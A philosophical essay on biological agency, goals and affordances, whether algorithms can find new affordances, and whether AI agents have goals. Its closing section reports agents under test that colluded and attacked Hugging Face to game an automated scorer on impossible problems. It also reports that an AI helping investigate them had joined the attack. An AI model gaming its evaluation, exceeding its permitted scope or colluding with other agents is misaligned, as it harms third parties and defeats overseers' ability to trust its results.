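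López-Díaz and Gershenson accept much of the demand for testability. They say that anyone who calls something an agent should specify its organisation, the conditions it needs to stay alive, and the interventions that would test the claim. The accounts of Di Paolo and Bich come closest to meeting this standard, because biologists can interfere with a cell's regulation and see whether it still keeps itself alive. DiFrisco and Gawne exclude from their main criticism such accounts, which explain agency instead of using it to explain other things. They add that these accounts probably don't need the word "agency".

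### Could an ecosystem have goals?

Buskell and Currie think Walsh's definition of an organism, as a system that regulates and forms itself, may fit ecosystems and lineages (lines of descent) as well as populations. It may also fit an ant colony, which regulates itself, and a community of predators and prey, which can keep its number of species stable. If so, the claim that organisms are central to biology means much less than it seemed to.

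Walsh could narrow the definition or accept that organisms exist at many scales. Buskell and Currie think that if he chooses the second, he might do better to speak of "teleological units" than of organisms. His view would then differ mainly in emphasis from that of evolutionary biologists who are already relaxed about what counts as an organism.

Bourrat and Barron propose a test for which things could have goals. Something is a candidate if it could maintain itself and reproduce after being moved to a random new place in its normal environment.

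| Moved | Where to | What would happen | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human gene | Elsewhere in the nucleus | Generally, the cell wouldn't copy it | No |
| A heart | Elsewhere in the body | It would fail unless surgeons reconnected it | No |
| A bacterium | Elsewhere in the water | It would live and divide | Yes |
| A honeybee colony | Another site | It would forage, grow and eventually split | Yes |

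The test explains why a heart can have a function without having goals of its own, but it doesn't exclude everything that worries Buskell and Currie. Between 1878 and 1904, people released six moose on Newfoundland, which had none, and the island now has around 100,000. A population of moose can therefore survive being moved at least as well as a single moose can.

To rule out goals in populations, we can return to the counterfactuals and ask whether a population would find another way to reach the same end. Isle Royale provides a natural test for a whole community. Its wolves had dwindled to two by 2016. If the community had the goal of keeping moose numbers steady, something else should have taken over the wolves' role, but the number of moose rose to about 2,000 by 2019. Moose do starve when there are too many of them, which limits the population, but they would starve whether or not this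 kept the population stable.

Honeybee colonies do better. If a colony loses many of its foragers, younger workers start foraging earlier than they otherwise would, so the colony reaches the same end in a different way. It also comes closer to Okasha's unity of purpose, because workers mostly reproduce through the queen, whereas moose compete for food and mates. In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson (2023) proposes measuring such differences by how much better a whole system solves problems than its parts do, particularly when the parts have to accept a short-term loss for a later gain.

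Lineages are the least promising candidates. A lineage changes over generations, but only its living members ever respond to anything.

The co-constitution thesis can allow colonies to be agents. A hollow tree affords nesting to a colony but only shelter to a single bee, so the colony and the bee would have different affordances as well as different goals. But a defender of the thesis has to specify whose goals and affordances she means. Otherwise she could explain away any result that conflicts with the thesis by switching from the bee to the colony.

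### What remains of the thesis?

If Walsh and Fulda are right, the co-constitution thesis is a claim about organisms, true or false regardless of what biologists find useful. The thesis doesn't depend on their further claim that causal explanations could never replace explanations that cite goals. Goals and affordances could partly constitute each other even if a physiologist could describe both in terms of molecules.

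Buskell and Currie suggest that natural selection explains how organisms came to have goals, which doesn't affect the thesis that agency, goals and affordances are co-constituted. But selection might also determine what a goal *is*, so that the moose seeks sodium only in the sense that selection favoured ancestors that found it. In that case, the lake's affordances may still depend on the moose's goals, but past affordances would only have caused those goals, not constituted them, so only half of the thesis would hold.

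If goals belong to our way of thinking about organisms, the thesis becomes a claim about concepts. Nobody could describe a moose as seeking sodium without also treating parts of its surroundings as helping or hindering it. For Dennett, this would be true of any system whose behaviour we can usefully predict by attributing goals to it, including a guided missile. For Desmond and Huneman, every rational investigator would have to think of organisms as having goals. The thesis would then be much harder to give up, but it would no longer be about what organisms are like apart from how we think of them, and experiments on worms could show only how useful the thesis was.

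If DiFrisco and Gawne are right, most organisms have neither agency nor goals in the sense the thesis requires. Biologists could still measure how the width of a gap compares with a bumblebee's wingspan, and study how earthworms change the soil they live in. The thesis would add nothing to their descriptions, which they could give in terms of bodies, abilities, feedback and selection.

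## Can the relation be captured by a computation?

If a biologist could describe a moose entirely in terms of its body, abilities, feedback and selection, she could presumably turn the description into a computer program. Roli and colleagues deny that any program could cover everything an organism might do. Jaeger and colleagues agree, and think this is because goals, actions and affordances generate one another. Both groups also appeal to an older conjecture by Rosen.

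By an algorithm, they mean any procedure that a universal Turing machine could carry out. Alan Turing described this idealised computer in the 1930s. It has unlimited memory and can do any calculation that an ordinary computer can. To say that no algorithm captures what organisms do could mean at least three things:

- No program can do some of the things organisms do, such as finding new affordances.
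- No program can reproduce or predict everything an organism might do.
- A program that reproduces an organism's behaviour still isn't an organism, just as a simulated storm isn't wet.

The claim about storms is the easiest to accept. Jaeger and colleagues point out that Turing's theory was originally a model of a human clerk calculating by rote, and they think it is a mistake to conclude that the brain or the world is a computer just because a computer can simulate it. But a simulated storm can give an accurate forecast, so this claim doesn't support the other two.

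### Uses that nobody can list

An engine block is meant to be part of a car's engine. It can also serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and someone could crack open a coconut on one of its corners. Roli and colleagues build their argument on such cases:

1. An object has indefinitely many uses. There may or may not be infinitely many, but nobody can know them all in advance.
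2. The uses have no natural order, so knowing some of them doesn't tell us where to look for the next.
3. Nobody can deduce one use from another. A paperweight only has to be heavy, so its use as a paperweight doesn't imply that it has hard, sharp corners.
4. Nobody can therefore write a complete list of the uses beforehand.
5. An algorithm can only deduce consequences from the objects, properties and relations that its programmer has defined, which Roli and colleagues call its ontology.
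6. No algorithm can therefore find a use that isn't already implicit in its ontology.
7. Organisms do find such uses, so they can do something that no algorithm can.

The co-constitution thesis is supposed to explain why an object's uses are indefinite. What someone can use it for depends on her goals, which depend on her repertoire and on what else her surroundings let her do, and all of these keep changing.

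Even if nobody can list all the uses of an object beforehand, a program might still find a new one. Turing's work implies that no program can list all the programs that run for ever. Yet a program can easily recognise many of them, such as any program whose only instruction is to go back to the start. So even where a complete list is provably impossible, a program can find items that nobody has listed. Every program will miss some, but organisms miss things too, and no crow or engineer will ever find all the uses of an engine block.

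The claim that an algorithm can't go beyond its ontology is more important to the argument, and it is ambiguous. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could infer how to open the coconut from the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against them breaks those things, and that coconuts are breakable. They say this wouldn't be a new affordance, because the programmer had already defined it. But a programmer could supply general facts about hardness and force without thinking of coconuts, and the program would then find a use she hadn't foreseen.

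Roli and colleagues could answer that the use was still implicit in what she supplied. But in that sense, a crow's discoveries may also be implicit in the state of its brain and the signals from its senses. Programs can find new uses if "new" means that nobody had foreseen them. If it means that the use doesn't follow from anything the system starts with or later takes in, we would need a separate argument that organisms find new uses at all.

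The comparison with Lego has a similar problem. However many bricks we have, the ways of joining them are fixed. With sticky tape and a knife, we can join the bricks in any way and cut them into any shape, so nobody can list the possible pieces any more. This shows that a list of whole bricks poorly describes what we can now build, but a program that represented the plastic as very small pieces could still represent the cut bricks. Similarly, a fixed alphabet doesn't restrict writers to its inventors' ideas, and people can see new uses for things even though they receive all their visual information through a fixed set of light-sensitive cells.

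Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *What is consciousness?*, make a stronger claim, that the uses of an object don't form a mathematical set. They argue that two sets are identical if they have the same members, and we can't prove that the uses of a screwdriver are the same as the uses of an engine block. But whether something is a set doesn't depend on what we can prove about its members. For centuries mathematicians discussed the set of even numbers greater than 2 that aren't the sum of two primes without knowing whether it had any members.

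They also argue that the mind must be partly quantum, because a use can be both possibly there and possibly not there, and they think no classical physical system could model this. But ordinary computers are classical systems, and they produce weather forecasts in which rain and no rain are both possible.

### The robot and the coconut

A program in a robot can learn from the world as well as from its programmer. Roli and colleagues therefore imagine a robot that has to open coconuts but can't break them by throwing them at a wall. Its only tool is an engine block it has been using as a paperweight. While moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. How would it know that these properties matter and that the block's having moved to the left doesn't?

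Opening the coconut may also take several steps, none of which shows that the robot is getting closer. They conclude that the robot could succeed only by luck. With five steps and a hundred options at each, a robot that gets no sign of progress until the end may have to try 100⁵, or ten billion, combinations. If it can tell after each step whether it chose correctly, it needs at most 500 tries.

So the argument works only if there are no signs of progress, and there could be some even if the steps can't be deduced from one another. A robot that has seen hard edges break plates, eggs and walnuts has some reason to try one on a coconut, even if it can't prove that this will work. Roli and colleagues reply to this sort of suggestion by saying that induction only extends categories we already have, as when we see many black ravens and conclude that all ravens are black. They are right that studying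 engine blocks as paperweights won't reveal how to open coconuts, but the robot may have studied other things, such as how walnuts break.

Kauffman and Roli concede that a robot, given a very long time, "can rarely find" a new series of affordances. That makes the task slow for a robot rather than impossible. They also say that evolution finds new affordances by chance and that selection then preserves them. If blind variation can find new affordances, a system doesn't have to know what it is looking for.

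Roli and colleagues' best evidence comes from artificial life, a field in which researchers try to create lifelike evolution inside computers. In a program called Avida, digital organisms compete, reproduce and sometimes become parasites. They observe that these organisms can exploit a new source of food only if the programmers gave it the property of being potential food, and that such simulations tend to stop producing greater complexity after a while. This is a real difference from the evolution of life on Earth, but it may arise because the simulated worlds are simple and contain few objects to find uses for, rather than because they are computed.

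### A regress of relevance

Jaeger and colleagues argue from what a formal problem requires, rather than from a list of uses. A formal problem needs a starting state, a goal, a set of permitted actions and some constraints, all of which chess has. No one has set out such a problem for a deer at the edge of a forest. The deer might attend to endless features, including the wind, a snapping twig and the shape of every leaf. Jaeger and colleagues call the deer's surroundings a "large world" and a chessboard a "small" one.

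Jaeger and colleagues argue that a deer has to single out what is relevant before it has a definite problem to solve. An algorithm for doing this would face the same endless regress as a rule for recognising when to apply other rules. Since organisms do manage it, they conclude that organisms do it without an algorithm.

The regress would also be a problem for organisms. If every choice of relevant features required an earlier choice, no finite organism could make the first one, however it worked. The regress therefore has to stop at something that responds to certain features without first working out that they are relevant. A bacterium's surface receptors do this, binding some chemicals and almost nothing else. Jaeger and colleagues themselves regard the bacterium's responses as inherited habits.

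An engineer can give a machine a similar starting point by choosing its sensors and how it initially responds to them. A system also does not always need to survey its options before ranking them. In the experiments on hungry worms, neurons balanced signals from the fructose barrier against those from the food odour, and no part of the worm first had to rule out irrelevant features such as the colour of the dish.

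Jaeger and colleagues would answer that a programmer chose the machine's starting point, whereas organisms pursue goals of their own. But the bacterium didn't choose its starting point either, including its receptors. Having goals of one's own may still be an important difference, but it concerns where goals come from and not what an algorithm can compute.

Jaeger and colleagues could say instead that organisms, unlike programs, can revise what they treat as relevant. They explain this by "opponent processing", in which different strategies compete and the organism keeps adjusting its commitment to each. For example, an animal may switch between searching for new food and exploiting the food it has found. They compare this process with natural selection, but programmers routinely write programs that generate variants, test them and keep the better ones. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that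 researchers have already described opponent processing in computational terms, but object that these descriptions take the organism's goals for granted.

They add that the things that could be relevant have no property common to them all. This makes a simple definition of relevance unlikely, but programs don't always need definitions. An email filter can learn to recognise junk mail from examples, even though no feature is common to all of it.

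### Rosen's conjecture

In Rosen's model of a cell, a function *f* makes the cell's products, Φ makes *f*, and β makes Φ from *f*. Rosen held that a system with such a loop is closed to efficient causation, meaning that every efficient cause comes from inside it, and so isn't a mechanism. A mechanism in his sense can be simulated by a computer and has a single largest model, which includes everything in its other models. According to Roli and colleagues, Rosen proved that a system closed to efficient causation has no largest model. They say he denied only that one formal model could ever capture all of its behaviour, not that computers can simulate some or even most of it.

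The controversy is partly about what Robert Rosen claimed. *Closing the Loop* (2024) points out that he never used the word "computable" in his 1991 book *Life Itself*. He wrote about machines, mechanisms and simulation, and readers have interpreted these terms in many ways.

Critics have also challenged the mathematics. Rosen obtained β from the rest of the model by assuming that, for a given product *b*, different versions of Φ always produce different versions of *f*. This lets us work backwards from *f* to the Φ that produced it, and β is that backward step. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) objects that the existence of β in a real system doesn't follow from the model's structure. Being able to infer Φ from *f* doesn't mean that an organism has a process that makes Φ from *f*. The paper recommends treating the existence of β as a postulate about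 living things.

In 2006 Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho went further and concluded that Rosen's central proof is wrong. According to *Integral Biomathics*, one of their objections is that the machines Rosen contrasted with organisms don't realistically represent what artificial life researchers build. If so, even a valid proof about Rosen's machines would leave open what those researchers could achieve.

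*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Rosen. It holds that his former student Aloisius Louie completed the proof using more rigorous mathematics, and that closure is all or nothing. We can approximate a curve as closely as we like with short straight lines, but the result never becomes curved. Similarly, the paper says, adding mechanical parts to a system never produces closure.

Even if Louie's proof is valid, it establishes its conclusion only for things that fit its definitions. A biologist would still have to show that real cells fit them, and that "mechanism" in the proof includes everything an ordinary computer can simulate. *From Maps to Metabolism* also accepts that every part and process in an organism can have a complete mechanical description. If a program contained all these descriptions and represented how the parts affect each other, it is hard to see which of the cell's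 movements it would have to leave out.

Self-reference alone doesn't make the relation uncomputable either. Roli and colleagues report that Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed Rosen's diagram in a programming language in 2009, using recursion, in which a function can refer to itself. Jaeger and colleagues reply that recursion is only feedback, whereas the parts of a cell build each other and none can start without the others. But a programmer could write two programs that repair each other's damaged code, and start them both at once, though neither would last long without the other.

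Such programs depend on the computer that runs them, and engineers made its processor and memory. Rosen's defenders can therefore say that a simulated cell isn't really closed to efficient causation. This is a good point, but it is the same one made earlier about the storm.

### What Gödel's theorem adds

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which derive theorems from axioms by fixed rules. If a system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program could list, then its language contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute. Jaeger and colleagues ask whether we should be surprised that the large world can't be completely formalised if even mathematics can't.

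This is an analogy. To turn it into an argument, somebody would have to specify a formal system meant to describe an organism, identify a behaviour that corresponds to one of the system's unprovable statements, and show that the organism can produce that behaviour. Neither Jaeger and colleagues nor Roli and colleagues do this.

Incompleteness also doesn't prevent exact simulation. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square on an endless grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends only on its present state and its eight neighbours. A computer can calculate every step exactly, but no program can correctly determine, for every pair of patterns, whether the first will ever lead to the second.

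Roli and colleagues use the comparison with Gödel more cautiously. Mathematicians still use arithmetic after his proof, and biologists can still use algorithms to study much of what organisms do. When an organism does something new, biologists can extend the model to include it, and Roli and colleagues insist only that the model will always need further extensions.

This concession leaves little of the claim that organisms do things no algorithm can. A program could reproduce any finite record of behaviour, such as every movement a crow makes in its life, simply by containing the record. The difficulty is writing the program before the crow has lived. This limit on prediction may be severe, particularly for evolution, where nobody can say in advance what the adjacent possible will contain. But we can't predict next year's weather in detail either, and few people would conclude that weather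 is beyond computation.

The concession matters less for the co-constitution thesis, which doesn't need the relation to be uncomputable. A database can record that Anna and Ben are neighbours and, when Ben moves out, delete both sides of the relation in a single step. A computer can also solve a pair of equations in which each unknown depends on the other. If goals and affordances partly constitute each other, a program could represent that too, as long as somebody had specified which goals and affordances to include.

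### Measuring which information matters

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) worked out part of the mathematics for such a program in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They start from syntactic information, the statistical correlation between a system and its surroundings, measured in bits. They define semantic information as the part of this information that helps the system continue to exist.

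To find this part, they compare what happens with what would happen if the correlations were scrambled. If we swapped rocks between fields, the rocks would be in much the same condition a year later, so a rock's correlation with its field does almost nothing to preserve it. But birds that remember where they have hidden food would do much worse if we moved them to random places.

The comparison needs a measure of how well a system has kept itself in existence, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call its viability. They mainly use negative entropy:

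V = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the system will be in state *x* at a chosen later time. V is zero if the system is certain to be in one state, and becomes more negative as the probability spreads over more states. The idea is that there are far more ways of being dead than of being alive, so a system that could end up in almost any state is probably not alive.

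Suppose an animal's food is on the left or the right, with equal probability, and the animal knows which. If it finds the food, it will be in a single living state. If it doesn't, it will die and end up in one of eight equally likely dead states. (The eight states are an invention to keep the sum short.)

| | Chance of being alive | Chance of each dead state | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal knows where the food is | 1 | 0 | 0 |
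| Its information is scrambled | 1/2 | 1/16 | −2.5 bits |

The animal has only one bit of information, which distinguishes left from right, but that bit raises its viability by 2.5 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert add that if the animal also had 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that made no difference to its survival, only one of its 1,001 bits would be meaningful. They find the meaningful part by scrambling as much of the information as they can without reducing viability. Information has negative value if it lowers viability, as it would for a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it.

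This measure makes part of the idea of relevance precise. The same fact about the surroundings can matter to one system and not to another, because its value depends on how the system uses it. The measure also identifies something that all relevant facts have in common, at least when survival is at stake.

However, the measure doesn't explain where goals come from. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function. The scientist also chooses the time scale and the boundary between the system and its surroundings. For example, information about the way to its home river would probably have a negative value for a salmon when measured over the months in which it migrates, spawns and dies, even though reaching the river is one of its goals. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that the system is still the same thing, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low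 entropy.

The measure also does not refute their view. It applies to a list of possible states that the scientist has already drawn up, and Roli and Jaeger deny that anyone can draw up a complete list for a real organism and its surroundings. The measure shows that we can compute what is relevant *within* a model, but it leaves open how an organism or a scientist arrives at a good model.

### Games without instructions

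Roli and colleagues concluded in 2022 that artificial intelligence based on algorithms couldn't find and exploit new affordances and so couldn't become generally intelligent. ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games published by the ARC Prize Foundation in 2026, comes fairly close to testing this. The player gets no instructions and has to discover by experiment what its actions do, which objects matter and what counts as winning. The scoring also compares the number of actions the player takes with the number that people needed, so a player that succeeds only after a very long blind search scores badly.

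People can solve all the games, but the leading AI models scored below 1 per cent when the games came out, as Roli and colleagues would have expected. However, their claim is about every algorithm, and the launch scores measure only the models of that time. A single model that scored well would be enough to challenge the claim.

Roli and colleagues could respond to a high score by saying that these games are small worlds. Their designers fixed every rule and possible move, much as Avida's programmers fixed what could be food, so there was nothing truly new to find. That is true of the games, but the player wasn't given the rules. The coconut robot was in the same position. The block's corners were hard all along, and the robot could supposedly discover only by luck that this mattered. A high score would therefore count heavily against that part of the argument, at least for simple artificial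 worlds. It wouldn't show that a robot could improvise with unfamiliar objects in a workshop, where nobody has fixed the possible moves in advance.

Success at these games also wouldn't show that a model has intrinsic goals. The designers decided what counts as winning, and the model tries to win because of its developers and testers. It could work out the aim of a game without having that aim as its own, just as a detective can discover what a burglar was after without wanting it herself. Nothing in the games makes the model's continued existence depend on how it plays.

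That possibility is a problem for Roli and colleagues, who hold that an algorithm can't identify new affordances *because* nothing matters to it. A model that did well without intrinsic goals would have discovered what its surroundings allow it to do, and which of these things would help it reach a goal that somebody else gave it. Roli and colleagues could refuse to call these discoveries affordances because only organisms have affordances. But then their claim that algorithms can't find new affordances would be true by definition, and it would no longer predict that an algorithm will fail at any particular task.

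## Do today's AI agents have goals in the same sense?

A thermostat has a set temperature, two actions (switching a heater on and switching it off), and a room that affords heating as long as the heater works. These depend on one another much as an organism's goals, repertoire of actions and affordances are supposed to. When the room is at 18 degrees, the thermostat switches the heater on if it is set to 20, but not if it is set to 16. If somebody disconnects the heater, the cold room no longer affords heating, whatever the set temperature.

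A thermostat stays set to 20 degrees after its heater is removed, and a caged bird still has the goal of migrating. Neither goal depends on a present opportunity to reach it, so this doesn't distinguish the thermostat from the bird. Plasticity doesn't either, since an engineer could add a second heater that comes on when the first one fails.

Anyone who thinks a bacterium has its own goals and a thermostat doesn't must therefore point to something besides the three-way structure. The usual answers are that the thermostat's goal comes from whoever set the dial, and that nothing marks the thermostat off as an individual. We could draw its boundary to include or exclude the heater, and its switching maintains neither boundary, whereas a bacterium builds the membrane that separates it from the water.

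These tests give a clear result for thermostats. They are harder to apply to current AI systems, because most of what these systems do comes from training rather than from rules that engineers wrote.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program is in some state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training alters the policy to increase the total reward the program can expect, with later rewards counting for less. For example, if each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73.

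Reinforcement learning researchers routinely call the programs they train agents. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that they are right to do so, but that programs trained by supervised learning aren't agents. In supervised learning, a program learns to give better outputs for inputs taken one at a time, such as labels for photographs. Reinforcement learning also takes into account how each output affects later inputs. For example, a program whose reward is behind a wall can learn to move away from the reward first to get around the wall.

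A program of this kind can also have affordances in a precise sense. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, define affordances by way of "intents". An intent is the outcome that an action should have. For each state *s*, the intent of action *a* gives a probability distribution *I*ₐ(*s*) over the states that should come next. The action satisfies its intent in that state, to within a tolerance ε, if

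d(*I*ₐ(*s*), *P*(· | *s*, *a*)) ≤ ε

Here *P*(· | *s*, *a*) is the distribution over the states that actually come next. The distance d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The program's affordances are all the state-action pairs in which the action satisfies its intent.

Suppose a program moves left, right, up or down on a three-by-three grid, and stays where it is if it hits the outer wall. There are 36 pairs of square and action, and 12 of them run into a wall. The grid therefore affords the other 24 if the intent is to change position, and 6 if the intent is only to move left. Now suppose every move fails one time in five. The intended outcome is to reach the next square with probability 1, but the program does so with probability 0.8 and stays put with probability 0.2, so the distance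 between the intended and actual outcomes is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The grid still affords the same 24 moves with a tolerance of 0.3, but none with a tolerance of 0.1.

These affordances depend on intents by definition, much as affordances depend on goals in Djedovic's account. But Khetarpal and colleagues deliberately keep intents separate from rewards. They say that a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone with an upset stomach, for whom drinking it would bring a negative reward, which is the same point Gibson made with his letterbox. So the reward, the nearest thing such a program has to a goal, can change while every affordance stays the same.

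The theory does not make intents depend on affordances. A programmer can supply the intents, a planning program can set them, or the agent can learn them. If the agent learned them from what its surroundings let it do, intents would depend on affordances too, but only through ordinary causation. So the theory exactly models only half of the co-constitution thesis, the claim that affordances depend on goals, and it does so for intents rather than goals.

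The purpose of these affordances is to speed up planning by limiting the actions a program considers. In one experiment, Khetarpal and colleagues required increasingly reliable outcomes before counting an action as an affordance. This left the program with fewer actions, and its plans got worse.

Rolf and Asada (2014) connect rewards with goals more directly in *Where do goals come from?*, by proving that any reward function can be rewritten in terms of a goal and the distance between that goal and the outcome of an action. They also distinguish goals from affordances, because an affordance is anything the agent could do, whereas a goal involves a desire to do it. When they gave a learning system rewards that depended only on what stood out visually, not on any task, it came to treat objects as things to reach for and learned to pick out its own hand.

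Nobody had specified reaching as a goal, so a system can acquire goals that its makers never listed. But Rolf and Asada still chose the reward. If every reward function amounts to a set of goals, then a system's goals come largely from whoever or whatever sets its rewards, and in reinforcement learning an engineer usually sets them.

### Does agency depend on who is looking?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reject the tests' assumption that there is a fact about where a system ends and whether it has a goal. They start from four conditions based on the 2009 definition of agency, and argue that for each one, we have to make a choice that the system itself doesn't settle before we can tell whether the system meets it. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

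- **Boundary.** We can count a stick as part of the person holding it or as part of her surroundings. In a learning program, we can draw the line around the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and which policy is best can depend on where we draw it.
- **Source of action.** A bird flaps its own wings, while a wrecking ball knocks a wall over. But whether a causal model identifies something as the source of its actions depends on which variables we put into the model.
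- **Goal.** We could say that a broken thermostat which always gives the same output has the goal of giving that output, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour at all is consistent with a reward that is always zero, because every action is then as good as every other.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which we could call adapting. We could also say that it never adapts, because it always treats the same input in the same way.

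The same argument applies to organisms. The neutrophil that hunts bacteria is an individual in one frame and part of a body in another, and a honeybee is either an agent or a component of a colony. Affordances also depend on where the agent's boundary is drawn. A high branch affords reaching if the stick is part of the person; otherwise the branch is out of her reach, but the stick affords extending that reach.

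Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples don't support so strong a claim. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet a physicist can still be wrong about how fast a train is moving relative to the track. A reward that is always zero fits whatever a program does because it predicts nothing. We can tell the broken thermostat from a working one by opening a window, since only the working one will respond. Abel and colleagues recognise that some frames may be more useful for prediction than others, but leave the principles for choosing between them to later research.

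A defender of the organisational account can add that a cell produces its own boundary, so the boundary isn't an observer's invention. Abel and colleagues could reply that caring about what a system produces is itself a choice of frame. That is true, but once we ask which of its own parts a system rebuilds, chemistry determines the answer. A bacterium rebuilds nearly all of its parts, and a thermostat rebuilds none. Frame-dependence therefore makes neutrophils and bees harder to classify, but it doesn't remove the difference between a bacterium and a thermostat.

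### The case against language-model agents

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and reason through problems. They turn it into what the industry calls an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, giving it some form of memory, and letting it work on a task over many steps.

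Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that it is a mistake to call AI systems "agents". As in his later work with colleagues, he traces an organism's goals to its self-production. He says an algorithm's goals are "always imposed from outside", by the people who supply its instructions, objectives, data and computing environment. He accepts that an algorithm can choose between tasks without human help, as a self-driving car does in traffic, but holds that it does so on behalf of someone else. In his view, training on huge datasets only makes it harder to see that the goals come from outside, because engineers set the objective indirectly.

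Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach a similar verdict by taking the conditions of the 2009 definition one at a time. (Barandiaran was one of its authors.)

On individuality, they point out that it is unclear what the agent would be. It could be the text passing through the model, the model's fixed set of mathematical operations, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is calculating. None of these produces or maintains itself. Once training is over, the model's own activity doesn't change it.

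A language model fails the condition of normativity because, unlike a bacterium, it doesn't risk breaking down if it handles its surroundings badly, and because its developers supplied the measure of error used to train it. Barandiaran and Almendros describe its behaviour as "purpose-structured" because the model learned from texts that people wrote with purposes in mind, but they don't think it has purposes.

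They cite as evidence that a language model doesn't detect its own mistakes unless somebody prompts it to look for them. They also mention that developers now build self-checking into models that reason step by step, which makes this evidence outdated. The theoretical point still holds, because a model can check its work against a standard that isn't its own.

Barandiaran and Almendros are less definite about whether an AI system is the source of what it does. A plain chatbot only reacts to prompts. But each word that a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, and with tools and memory this lets it partly direct its own activity. They compare a model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on written notes to carry out a plan. Tools and memory make a model more active, but it still doesn't maintain itself, so they still conclude that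 it isn't a genuine agent.

They don't think goals come only from metabolism. They think habits can also sustain one another, and that a person's aims as a philosopher, for example, come from a network of such habits rather than from the need for food. This makes their position less secure than Jaeger's, because it is easier to imagine a machine with self-sustaining habits than one that builds its own body.

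### The case for a functional view

Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, distinguishes two ways of deciding whether something is an agent. We can check whether it has the right internal organisation, as a physiologist would, or observe its behaviour, as a field biologist would with a new species they can't dissect. Jaeger, Barandiaran and Almendros take the first approach, while Walsh's definition of a goal by persistence and plasticity fits the second.

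In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung proposes measuring agency along five dimensions, mostly by looking at what a system can do. His minimal standard for having goals requires persistence and, following Dennett, that attributing goals to the system helps us predict it. A chess program meets this standard, but a pocket calculator doesn't. The table shows Dung's view of bacteria and chatbots, and applies the same criteria to a language model with tools.

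| Dimension | Bacterium | Chatbot without tools | Language-model agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing goals | Yes, minimally | Yes, minimally | Yes |
| Starting and sustaining its own activity | Yes | No, it waits for a prompt | Partly: someone starts it, but it can continue alone |
| Affecting the world without a human go-between | Yes | No | Yes, at least through computers |
| Planning, with learned means to later ends | No | Limited | Yes |
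| Acting for reasons that it can reflect on | No | Doubtful | Disputed |

If the last column is right, a language-model agent can plan in ways that a bacterium can't, but is worse at starting to act on its own. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, agrees that something external, such as a request or a schedule, usually sets today's agents going. But he thinks that whether an agent is autonomous or acts for somebody else depends on whether anyone holds a revocable mandate over it, not on where its goals came from.

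Dung deliberately keeps his account neutral about origins. He argues that a theory shouldn't rule out in advance that something with no evolutionary history could be an agent, because it would then be no use for explaining how artificial systems differ from one another. This is a good reason to have such a concept, but it doesn't show that the concept matches what biologists mean by an organism's own goals. Jaeger could accept every entry in the table and still say that it measures how well something serves as a tool.

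Some functional definitions also leave out many organisms. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent as something that can model what would happen if it acted in different ways. That excludes thermostats and probably admits some programs that plan ahead. But a bacterium only has an inherited tendency to keep swimming when sugar levels rise, which probably doesn't amount to a model of alternatives. If it doesn't, a chess program could be an agent even though *E. coli* is not, which is the opposite of Jaeger's view.

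### An aim that nobody assigned

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve because of mistakes in the test. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Without being told to, about 1,200 of them contacted one another and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited a small team organised by the research non-profit METR to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the automated scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. The agents wanted the scorer to pass them on problems they couldn't solve. Their written reasoning showed they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks. Some also risked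 failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group.

These motives are uncertain, because the investigators inferred them largely from what the agents wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour. There was also far too much material for the investigators to read, so they relied on AI systems to analyse it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one of these systems had taken part in the attack, and that the team couldn't be confident they would notice if it had lied to them.

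If the team is right about the motive, Jaeger can easily explain the attack. OpenAI set the tasks, and its training had presumably rewarded success at similar ones. The agents attacked a company to learn about the scorer, and learning about the scorer was a means to being counted as successful. That final objective came from people, so the agents were pursuing someone else's goal, though in an unwelcome way.

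But OpenAI had asked the agents to solve the problems, not to get a pass from the scorer. An agent that solves a problem usually gets the pass too, but when a problem was impossible, the agents still pursued the pass. No designer or user had chosen that aim. Jaeger could answer that people can impose a goal by accident, just as someone who sets a thermostat to 25 when she means 20 has still set it to 25. This is a fair reply, but it changes what "imposed" means. It replaces the claim that algorithms have only the goals people give them with the claim that people's actions caused whatever goals algorithms have.

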